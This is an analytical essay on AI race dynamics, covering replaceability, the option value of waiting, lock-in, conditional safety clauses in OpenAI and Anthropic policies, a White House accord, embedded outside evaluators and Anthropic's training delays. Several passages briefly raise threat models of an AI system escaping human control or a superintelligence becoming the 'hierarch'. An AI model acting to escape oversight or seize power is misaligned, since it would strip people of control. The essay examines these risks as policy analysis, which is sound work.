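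In Gan's model, whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on what would have happened without it. The risk was 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three, or 66% with three if safety research became 25% more productive. A third lab that brought about this improvement would raise the risk from 53% to 66% if there would otherwise have been only two labs, but lower it from 75% to 66% if an ordinary company would otherwise have been the third.

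The case for entering the race depends on replaceability, the idea that another serious competitor would appear even if the new developer stayed out. This is easier to believe now that the field is crowded than it was in 2015, when OpenAI's founders entered the race and Google was far ahead.

Rivals' hiring records and internal messages could provide better evidence of influence. Amodei's claim about recruits implies that rivals adopted particular practices soon after losing candidates over them, and the records could show whether that happened. Without such records, similar practices at two companies could mean that one copied the other or that both responded to the same pressure.

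### Racing to set an example

Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that this leads its rivals to do both. This might be worthwhile if the "top" were safe enough, but Mowshowitz thinks it is "still woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied Anthropic completely would still be in great danger, and would reach that point sooner.

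Amodei had already accepted part of this criticism. In his November essay he wrote that his strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but well enough, and that its record supports the strategy. In October he had listed nine decisions that he said helped safety at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to keep Anthropic's Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while the company strengthened their safeguards against cyberattacks.

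These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but much weaker evidence that the total risk has fallen, because that also depends on how its rivals responded. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If that model's developer didn't copy the safeguards, Anthropic's caution gave the world a few months to repair those flaws.

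Mowshowitz also argues that a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic's own statements differ on this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. If the footnote is right, Anthropic could drop back and relieve some of the pressure on its rivals to hurry, though it would lose some influence. It would also be less likely to build the first superintelligence, which is a loss if it is much safer than whoever replaces it at the front. In the example, cutting its chance of being first from a half to a tenth reduces safety by four points, so dropping back makes sense only if the reduction in hurry outweighs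 that and any lost influence.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise one of its practices to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about that practice. A larger problem is that this kind of competition favors practices that rivals can adopt without falling far behind. Publishing a framework sets a company back only a little, but slowing down sets it back a lot unless the others slow down too. Amodei's plan reflects this difference. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own, but asked for coordination across the industry, with help from governments, to limit the speed of progress.

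### Is any developer careful enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think every AI company is far too careless for the differences between them to matter, so a more careful one would not make the race safer. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI developers to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' specific warnings and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at most. They write that AI company leaders cannot give even a mildly detailed plan that deals with the main technical problems. If they are right, a careful developer's risk of disaster might be 95% and its rival's 96%. The newcomer's care would then barely reduce the danger, even if rivals copied its practices.

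In the 1980s, anesthesiologists cut their death rates about a hundredfold by adopting simple monitoring standards, after decades of treating those deaths as unavoidable. Amodei hopes good practice can bring this kind of improvement to AI. But anesthesiologists had a long record of failures to learn from, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have to align a superintelligence on the first try.

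Anthropic's 2023 statement says nobody knows how hard AI safety will be, and describes three possibilities. If safety is easy, Anthropic's work will mostly help people get the benefits sooner. If it is difficult but possible, the company can find safe methods and spread them. If it is essentially impossible, the company's role is to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm", so that the world can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. On this view, a careful company at the frontier is useful even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because the company could help prove them right.

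However, Anthropic also wrote that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful AI exists. Proof of the danger might then arrive too late for an alarm to help. The company said it should always act as though it may be in the worst case until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Competing to build the strongest models doesn't seem to follow from that rule, unless the company is confident that warning signs will appear before AI becomes that powerful.

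In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that disaster is certain "both a false and self-fulfilling" one. It could be self-fulfilling if it led the most careful people to leave AI development to everyone else. But Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is avoidable, since they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They disagree with Anthropic about whether careful people do more good by building AI well or by helping to prevent its development.

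Soares, writing as So8res, is not sure whether it is acceptable for a company to build a technology that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than others. But he thinks that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and that Anthropic is not living up to this duty. Amodei could point to his November proposals for a law limiting how fast companies let AI improve itself. No company has yet slowed its rivals by setting an example, but such a law would slow both Anthropic and its rivals.

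## What does the argument miss when a choice cannot be undone?

The break-even formula compares building advanced AI now with never building it. Developers can usually also wait, learn more and then decide. Waiting would matter much less if, as the fifth premise assumes, they could always launch, see what went wrong and repair it.

Economists studying land use worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, showed that an irreversible project can have a positive expected value and still be worse than waiting to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that people could clear for farming. They know roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information.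 If they keep the forest this year, they can still clear it next year, but they cannot undo clearing it. Keeping it therefore has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a developer who launches an AI system now has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected value of launching is 80 − 60 = 20, so a developer who compares launching only with never launching will launch. Now suppose further research would reveal which case holds but lower the payoff by 5 either way. The developer could then launch in the good case and stop in the bad one, so the expected value of waiting is 80 − 5 = 75.

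Waiting is better by 55 because it removes an expected loss of 60 and gives up only 5. The developer in this example cares only about average outcomes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that this kind of option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that taking an irreversible step at once can still be right, even when more information is on its way. If the bad case had a 1% chance instead of 20%, launching now would be worth 96 and waiting 94. They object to leaving the prospect of learning out of the calculation, which always makes waiting look worse than it is.

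### When a rival may not wait

The developer in the example could wait safely because nobody else was going to launch. Now let r be the chance that a rival launches blind while the developer is still doing its research. If the rival's launch goes well, the developer is left with 20 instead of 100, and if it goes badly, everyone loses 300. A blind launch by the rival is therefore worth 16 − 60 = −44 to the developer, and waiting is worth

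(1 − r) × 80 − r × 44 − 5 = 75 − 124r

| Chance that the rival launches (r) | Value of waiting | Compared with launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 55 better |
| 25% | 44 | 24 better |
| 44% | 20 | about equal |
| 75% | −18 | 38 worse |
| 100% | −49 | 69 worse |

Waiting beats launching only while r, the chance that the rival launches before the research is finished, is below about 44%. The rival doesn't make the research less informative, but the results may come too late to use. If the rival has a 5% chance of launching each month, waiting is worthwhile for research that takes six months but not for research that takes a year.

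Competition leaves the probability of the bad case unchanged but removes most of the reason to wait. If two developers each put the other's chance of launching at 50%, both will launch without knowing whether the bad case holds, although each would rather wait if it could trust the other to do the same.

A smaller prize for launching first would also favor waiting. If the first to launch gave 20 of its 100 to the other, waiting would be better at any r below 60%. A worse catastrophe also strengthens the case for waiting, unless the rival is certain to launch. In that case the size of the loss cancels out, as it does in Tan's model.

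Competition doesn't always have this effect. Tan describes an earlier model of research races by the economist Helen Weeds, in which enough uncertainty makes both rivals hold back. But a firm in that model can lose only its own investment and can avoid that loss by waiting, while an AI developer that waits can still lose everything if someone else's AI goes wrong.

### A race that is hard to leave

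Long before launch, a developer can lose the option to wait. AI development could lead to three kinds of lock-in, meaning situations that become very hard or impossible to reverse. Competitors may be unable to leave the race, society may be unable to withdraw the technology, and whoever wins may make their values or power permanent.

The economist Brian Arthur studied how people get stuck with a choice that nobody planned. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. They choose more or less at random at first, but once one side is well ahead, it becomes the sensible choice and soon everyone drives there. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side wins, even if the other side would have been better.

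Many technologies work the same way, because engineers improve whatever people already use. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, the other half have the opposite tastes, and each sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. If B happens to get 21 sales ahead, even buyers who initially preferred A get more value from B, and everyone chooses B from then on. At that point, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 for A would win those buyers back. Once B is 100 sales ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 8. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

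Commitments to the AI race build on each other much as commitments to a product do. Investors supply money because they expect rapid progress, companies use it to order chips and data centers years ahead, and employees hold shares whose value depends on the plan succeeding. A rational actor should ignore money already spent, since stopping won't bring it back, but should consider debts, contracts and valuations, because a company that stops still has to pay its suppliers and has less income to do it with. A company that could easily have afforded a pause in 2021 might not survive one now.

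Governments also become committed to the race. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An official who has told voters the country must win will find it hard to argue later for slowing down.

The Manhattan Project began largely from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that it would not, but they seem to have made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they were told. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that fear of a German bomb was already fading that year as the war turned in the Allies' favor.

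The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

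Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined the bomb project because of Germany had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He couldn't argue with them when he left, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss his reasons. He was to let his colleagues believe that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

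The Manhattan Project began mainly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb, but the people in charge did not reconsider whether to continue once that threat had gone. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan still gave the project a real purpose, so momentum alone doesn't explain why it continued. The equivalent today would be good evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence. American companies would still have investors to repay, and plenty of people could think of another reason to continue.

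### A technology that is hard to withdraw

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful once it is too late to remove it. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once pupils and teachers rely on them, it may be impossible to take them away, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

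In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident that the technology is safe. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has dropped to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

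Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. The model's formula gives the following adoption dates if the harm in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces.

| Yearly growth of the new technology (old: 2%) | First sectors adopt after | All sectors have adopted after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 59 years |

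The faster-growing technology is worth adopting sooner in the safest sectors, but it takes 16 years longer to reach the most dangerous ones. Here AI's enormous promise is a reason to take more time, though people often treat it as a reason to hurry. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so sectors that can't give it up suffer growing harm. Its benefits also last so long that losing the first few years of them makes little difference to the total.

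That result holds only if the harm is greater than the benefit. If the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some delay is still worthwhile.

Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, while the damage falls on democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it could do to others, or letting companies in less dangerous sectors adopt the technology freely while barring the rest until it has a longer record.

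The model covers harm that stays in the sectors using the technology. If the danger is that one system in one data center escapes control, keeping AI out of hospitals and power stations gives much less protection. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the 10% risk they took from a survey of experts because they were considering lesser harms as well as extinction. Their figure of 40 to 60 years is therefore a better guide to how fast AI should spread through the economy than to when somebody should build superintelligence.

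### Values and power that never change

The most extreme kind of lock-in would keep somebody's goals in force forever. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make this technically possible. Regimes have always eventually changed because rulers die, successors have other ideas and officials stop obeying. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators could store exact copies of its goals and use them to correct any drift. They could also keep a copy of the original system to settle disputes about what the institution's founders meant. An institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

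Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a future is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely. Somebody would first need enough power to stop everyone else from interfering, and some people hope to gain that power by winning the race. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive lead could replace today's rivalry between countries with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence out of human control "might itself become the hierarch".

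Irreversibility affects the calculation even if the AI works exactly as its developer intended. Suppose that, in the example, a quarter of the good launches let a small group make its values permanent, and that those launches are therefore worth zero instead of 100. Then the expected value of launching now falls from 20 to zero. The loss can be large even if the group isn't wicked. For example, if a government in 1700 had been able to make its moral opinions permanent, slavery might still be legal.

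A society that permanently fixes the wrong values can't correct the mistake. This is a reason to delay even permanent commitments that could be welcome, such as a lasting guarantee against extinction or tyranny, since the society can still make them later.

### Waiting uses up options too

People who favor speed can use the same argument against waiting, because waiting also has effects that nobody can undo. Someone who dies of cancer during a pause can't benefit from a later treatment. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen before an AI that could have prevented it exists, and a country that loses its lead may never get it back. The OECD finds the same problem in climate policy. Governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions, which is a reason to wait for better science, but they can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait.

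In the example, these losses together make up the loss from waiting, which was only 5. Without a rival, waiting is better than launching as long as that loss is below 60. If the rival has a 25% chance of launching, the loss must be below 29. Someone who counts only people alive today will usually put the loss much higher than someone who mainly fears extinction, which is why Bostrom's rule led to a far shorter wait than Binder's. The case for waiting is therefore strong when the research is quick and weakens with each additional year.

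A project that is postponed may also never happen. Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, study organizations that can carry out only a limited number of projects at once. A postponed project has to compete with newer ones, so the organization may never return to it, even after learning that it was a good idea. That is a reason to decide sooner than Arrow and Fisher's model suggests. It applies better to a slow-moving treaty organization than to AI companies, which would probably return to superintelligence after a delay.

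Bostrom's objections are about how pauses would work in practice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do more harm than the delay itself. A pause might come too early and look pointless, so people refuse a later one when they need it. It might push the work into secret programs, less careful countries, or, if governments exempt national security, the military. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without improving safety.

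Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, while developers are forbidden to use them. AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, before people had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

Two of Bostrom's dangers are themselves lock-ins. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful surveillance system that governments would keep and misuse. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which would make the option to launch later worthless.

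Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the dangers on his list are, and some of them can't occur together. For example, a pause that everyone evades won't deprive humanity of superintelligence forever. He accepts that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, such as increasing funding for safety research. His list is most useful as a guide to designing a pause. A pause that covered military projects and had a fixed end date would avoid several of the problems, although a fixed date could also force a launch before the research was finished.

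### What would anyone learn?

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. If the research in the example revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 15, compared with 20 for launching at once. But partial information can be enough. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only some of the bad cases. Without a rival, the test is worth waiting for if it catches more than one in twelve of them. If the rival has a 25% chance of launching in the meantime, the test has to catch nearly half.

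Bostrom also models tests of this kind. Researchers have built AGI and consider seven values for its risk of causing a catastrophe equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99%, so their initial estimate is 50%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system's probability of failing equals its current risk. If they could run a test immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

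With information like this, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and go on working if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that in most of his scenarios this plan leads to a short delay. He adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, so a company that would launch regardless gains nothing by waiting for them.

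Some facts about a technology, however, can be learned only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann compare drilling for oil off California with clearing land that may contain medicinal plants. An oil company has to drill a few wells to find out what is there, whereas biologists can study the plants without clearing the land. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for at least some development becomes stronger. How much development they need depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

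Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the new technology. Gans assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use makes people more likely to notice it.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should adopt it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can learn by using it and abandon it after the first period, they should adopt it for all possible uses when the chance is below 40%, because what they learn makes up for an expected initial loss. (Gans's printed formula gives 67% because of a sign error in the last step.) If they can't abandon it, they should adopt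 it for all uses only when the chance is below 14%. At 20%, they should begin with two-thirds of the uses.

Gans writes about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can notice and survive. Releasing AI widely may well be the quickest way to learn about these harms, provided people can still withdraw it. Loss of control over a superintelligence is different, because the first clear sign of harm from using it might be the catastrophe itself. Developers would have to learn about that danger beforehand, from weaker systems or from tests on an unreleased system.

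## Do people and companies behave as the models predict?

In most models of the AI race, a developer that expects its rivals to hurry does better by hurrying too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple game of this kind. They based the game on evolutionary models that Han and colleagues have developed since 2020, in which the highest-earning strategies spread because others copy them.

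Two players competed for at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned more immediately. But a player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback, and the risk of this rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose unsafe development half the time ran a 30% risk.

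Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and more unsafe play from people more willing to take risks in general. But players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development almost equally often, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. For example, if the chance of an unsafe choice was 50% after the opponent played safe, it would be about 65% after the opponent played unsafe.

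The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. In one of the two most complete regressions, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just played safe (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. Both regressions also imply that when a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play.

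Falling behind also made unsafe choices less risky in this game, because only players who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player far behind could take the higher immediate payoff with little danger, so players who were behind could have chosen the unsafe option without any fear of losing.

These patterns all came from a search that began after the planned tests failed, so a new experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. An opponent's unsafe move may also have been a response to the player's earlier unsafe move. Pairing people with a computer that follows a fixed script would show more clearly who was responding to whom.

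The biggest difference between the game and the AI race is that a player's unsafe choices could cause a setback only for that player, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would hold back to protect everyone. But if people hardly distinguish between a 60% and a 90% maximum risk to themselves, developers may not respond to a shared danger as precisely as the models assume.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their game with four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then respond to the opponent's last move, or start unsafe and then respond in the same way. When successful strategies spread strongly, always playing unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then responding does best at 60%, and starting safe and then responding does best at 90%. The researchers had to add a lot of randomness to match what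 people actually did, so the model describes the players only loosely. Starting safe and then responding resembles a rule that AI companies have started writing into their safety policies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and the change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

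The clause requires a company to stay more careful than the careless developer, so the company can't lower its safeguards to that developer's level. But if several companies adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The requirement not to increase the overall risk may not prevent this. Once criminals can get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company adds less danger by relaxing its own safeguards, so the change is easier to justify.

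Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the company writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The current version, in effect since July, has an appendix on what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations.

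| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival is careless | No commitment to delay |

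The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

This is close to the best strategy in the coordination game, where a developer holds back if it expects the others to. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every close rival. If it had four close rivals, and each had an independent 80% chance of showing that its safety measures were strong, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%. Anthropic accepts in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promise would be more useful if rivals revealed more, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes restraint harder.

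The last row describes the situation in which most of the models predict racing. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise to pause.

Neither company gave up any income by adding these clauses, and both avoided a possible future loss. OpenAI acted ten months before Anthropic, but that doesn't show that Anthropic copied it. A defender of Anthropic could say that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. Even so, Anthropic dropped the commitment most likely to slow it down, although it had hoped to start a race to the top.

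### A statement and four endorsements

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It eventually gathered 1,171 signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Most employees probably risked little by signing, since their own chief executives or chief scientists had often signed too, and the statement did not require any company to do anything. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another AI company, Thinking Machines, said it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. In the coordination game, two developers that would each prefer to hold back may still race if neither knows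 what the other prefers. A public list of names from both companies makes that mistake less likely.

The chief executives followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., though Hassabis said the details still needed work.

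At least three of the four had expressed similar opinions before. Hassabis and Amodei had said much the same at Davos in January, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported. Musk had signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Martin says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description fits a coordination game at least as well.

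Martin also notes that AI stocks fell that week, so even talking about a slowdown may lower share prices. Altman had said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This decision didn't depend on Anthropic doing the same, and Anthropic went public in November. But OpenAI could still raise money privately, and by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying the flotation protected OpenAI from some shareholder pressure but did not in itself slow its research.

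### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest case of one company following another is OpenAI's commitment to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in his September essay. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes these evaluators as outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops who would monitor a developer's safety practices. Anthropic committed to them in the essay, and OpenAI had done the same by 16 September.

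Both companies then acted on the promise. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example on somewhat looser terms, since it can redact confidential information and also ask evaluators to delay publication.

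Companies that let outside evaluators in risk embarrassment and leaks, but they don't have to slow down. The evaluators could still help them slow down later. METR now works inside two of the closest rivals, and its reports could help each judge whether the other is being careful, unless the companies redact the parts that would show it.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary, so the accord isn't legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The text mentions future laws or regulations,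 but only vaguely.

Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, each lab still has as much to gain from speeding up as before, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

The accord could still help. In Gan's model, the danger would fall considerably if audits led companies to do much more safety work, even though the companies would race harder. Audits could also slow development if auditors could stop a company from training or launching a model, but under the accord, a company that ignored them would face no penalty.

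The companies gave up little by signing the accord. All six signed at the same time, so none had to go first, and each could keep developing AI at the same pace. Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose sales if they agreed to train fewer models. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

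The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept the agreement, but they cover how companies check their work and don't limit the pace of development.

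### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on its own in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

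Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect on safety. If one of three racing labs reached every later stage six weeks late, and its rivals didn't react, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. If all three labs were six weeks late, it would fall to about 72%. A delay in pretraining may reduce the risk less, because researchers can use the time and chips for other work on capability.

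In the same model, a short delay makes little difference to a lab's expected payoff. A lab that arrived six weeks late would lose nearly 4% of that payoff through the wait and its lower chance of winning, but it would gain about as much from the lower risk of catastrophe. The two nearly cancel out because, in equilibrium, each lab has already chosen a speed at which going slightly slower or faster has almost no effect on its payoff. A company that takes the danger seriously could therefore delay by a few weeks out of self-interest. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the same decision, since better security protects its most valuable property from theft.

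Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted alone about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This is a fairly direct measure of how much its restraint depends on theirs.

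Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company that holds back a release may lose sales to competitors, but it can still use the model in its own research. The waiting period addresses this internal use, but only for two weeks.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence so far that a leading company will slow down without waiting for the others. It went further than the company's policy had promised in a close race. But rivals learned of it only when Amodei published his essay on 30 November, so it is too early to say whether any will do the same. Anthropic also has not adopted a general rule for how fast it should develop AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans to publish policy proposals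 on the pace of development in January.

### Why would companies ask to be slowed down?

On the night of the September endorsements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves, often by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter.

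His challenge wasn't a fair test of sincerity, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma loses if it slows down alone. Anthropic has still partly met the challenge, with a delay of weeks.

A company could ask for a joint slowdown out of self-interest, so the request doesn't prove that it is acting for the public good. In Gan's model, the three labs' combined payoff is more than three times as high under a common rule as in a race.

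Sacks's suspicion fits some proposals better than others. A large company can more easily afford lawyers, auditors and licenses than a small one, so rules that require them may protect it from competition. But a limit on how fast the best models improve would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Still, a company could support both kinds of rule and hope that only those that benefit it become law.

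In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue for harm, than have the government approve models. Sacks also told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Ordinary liability wouldn't deter developers from risking extinction, though, so Tan wants them to pay in advance.

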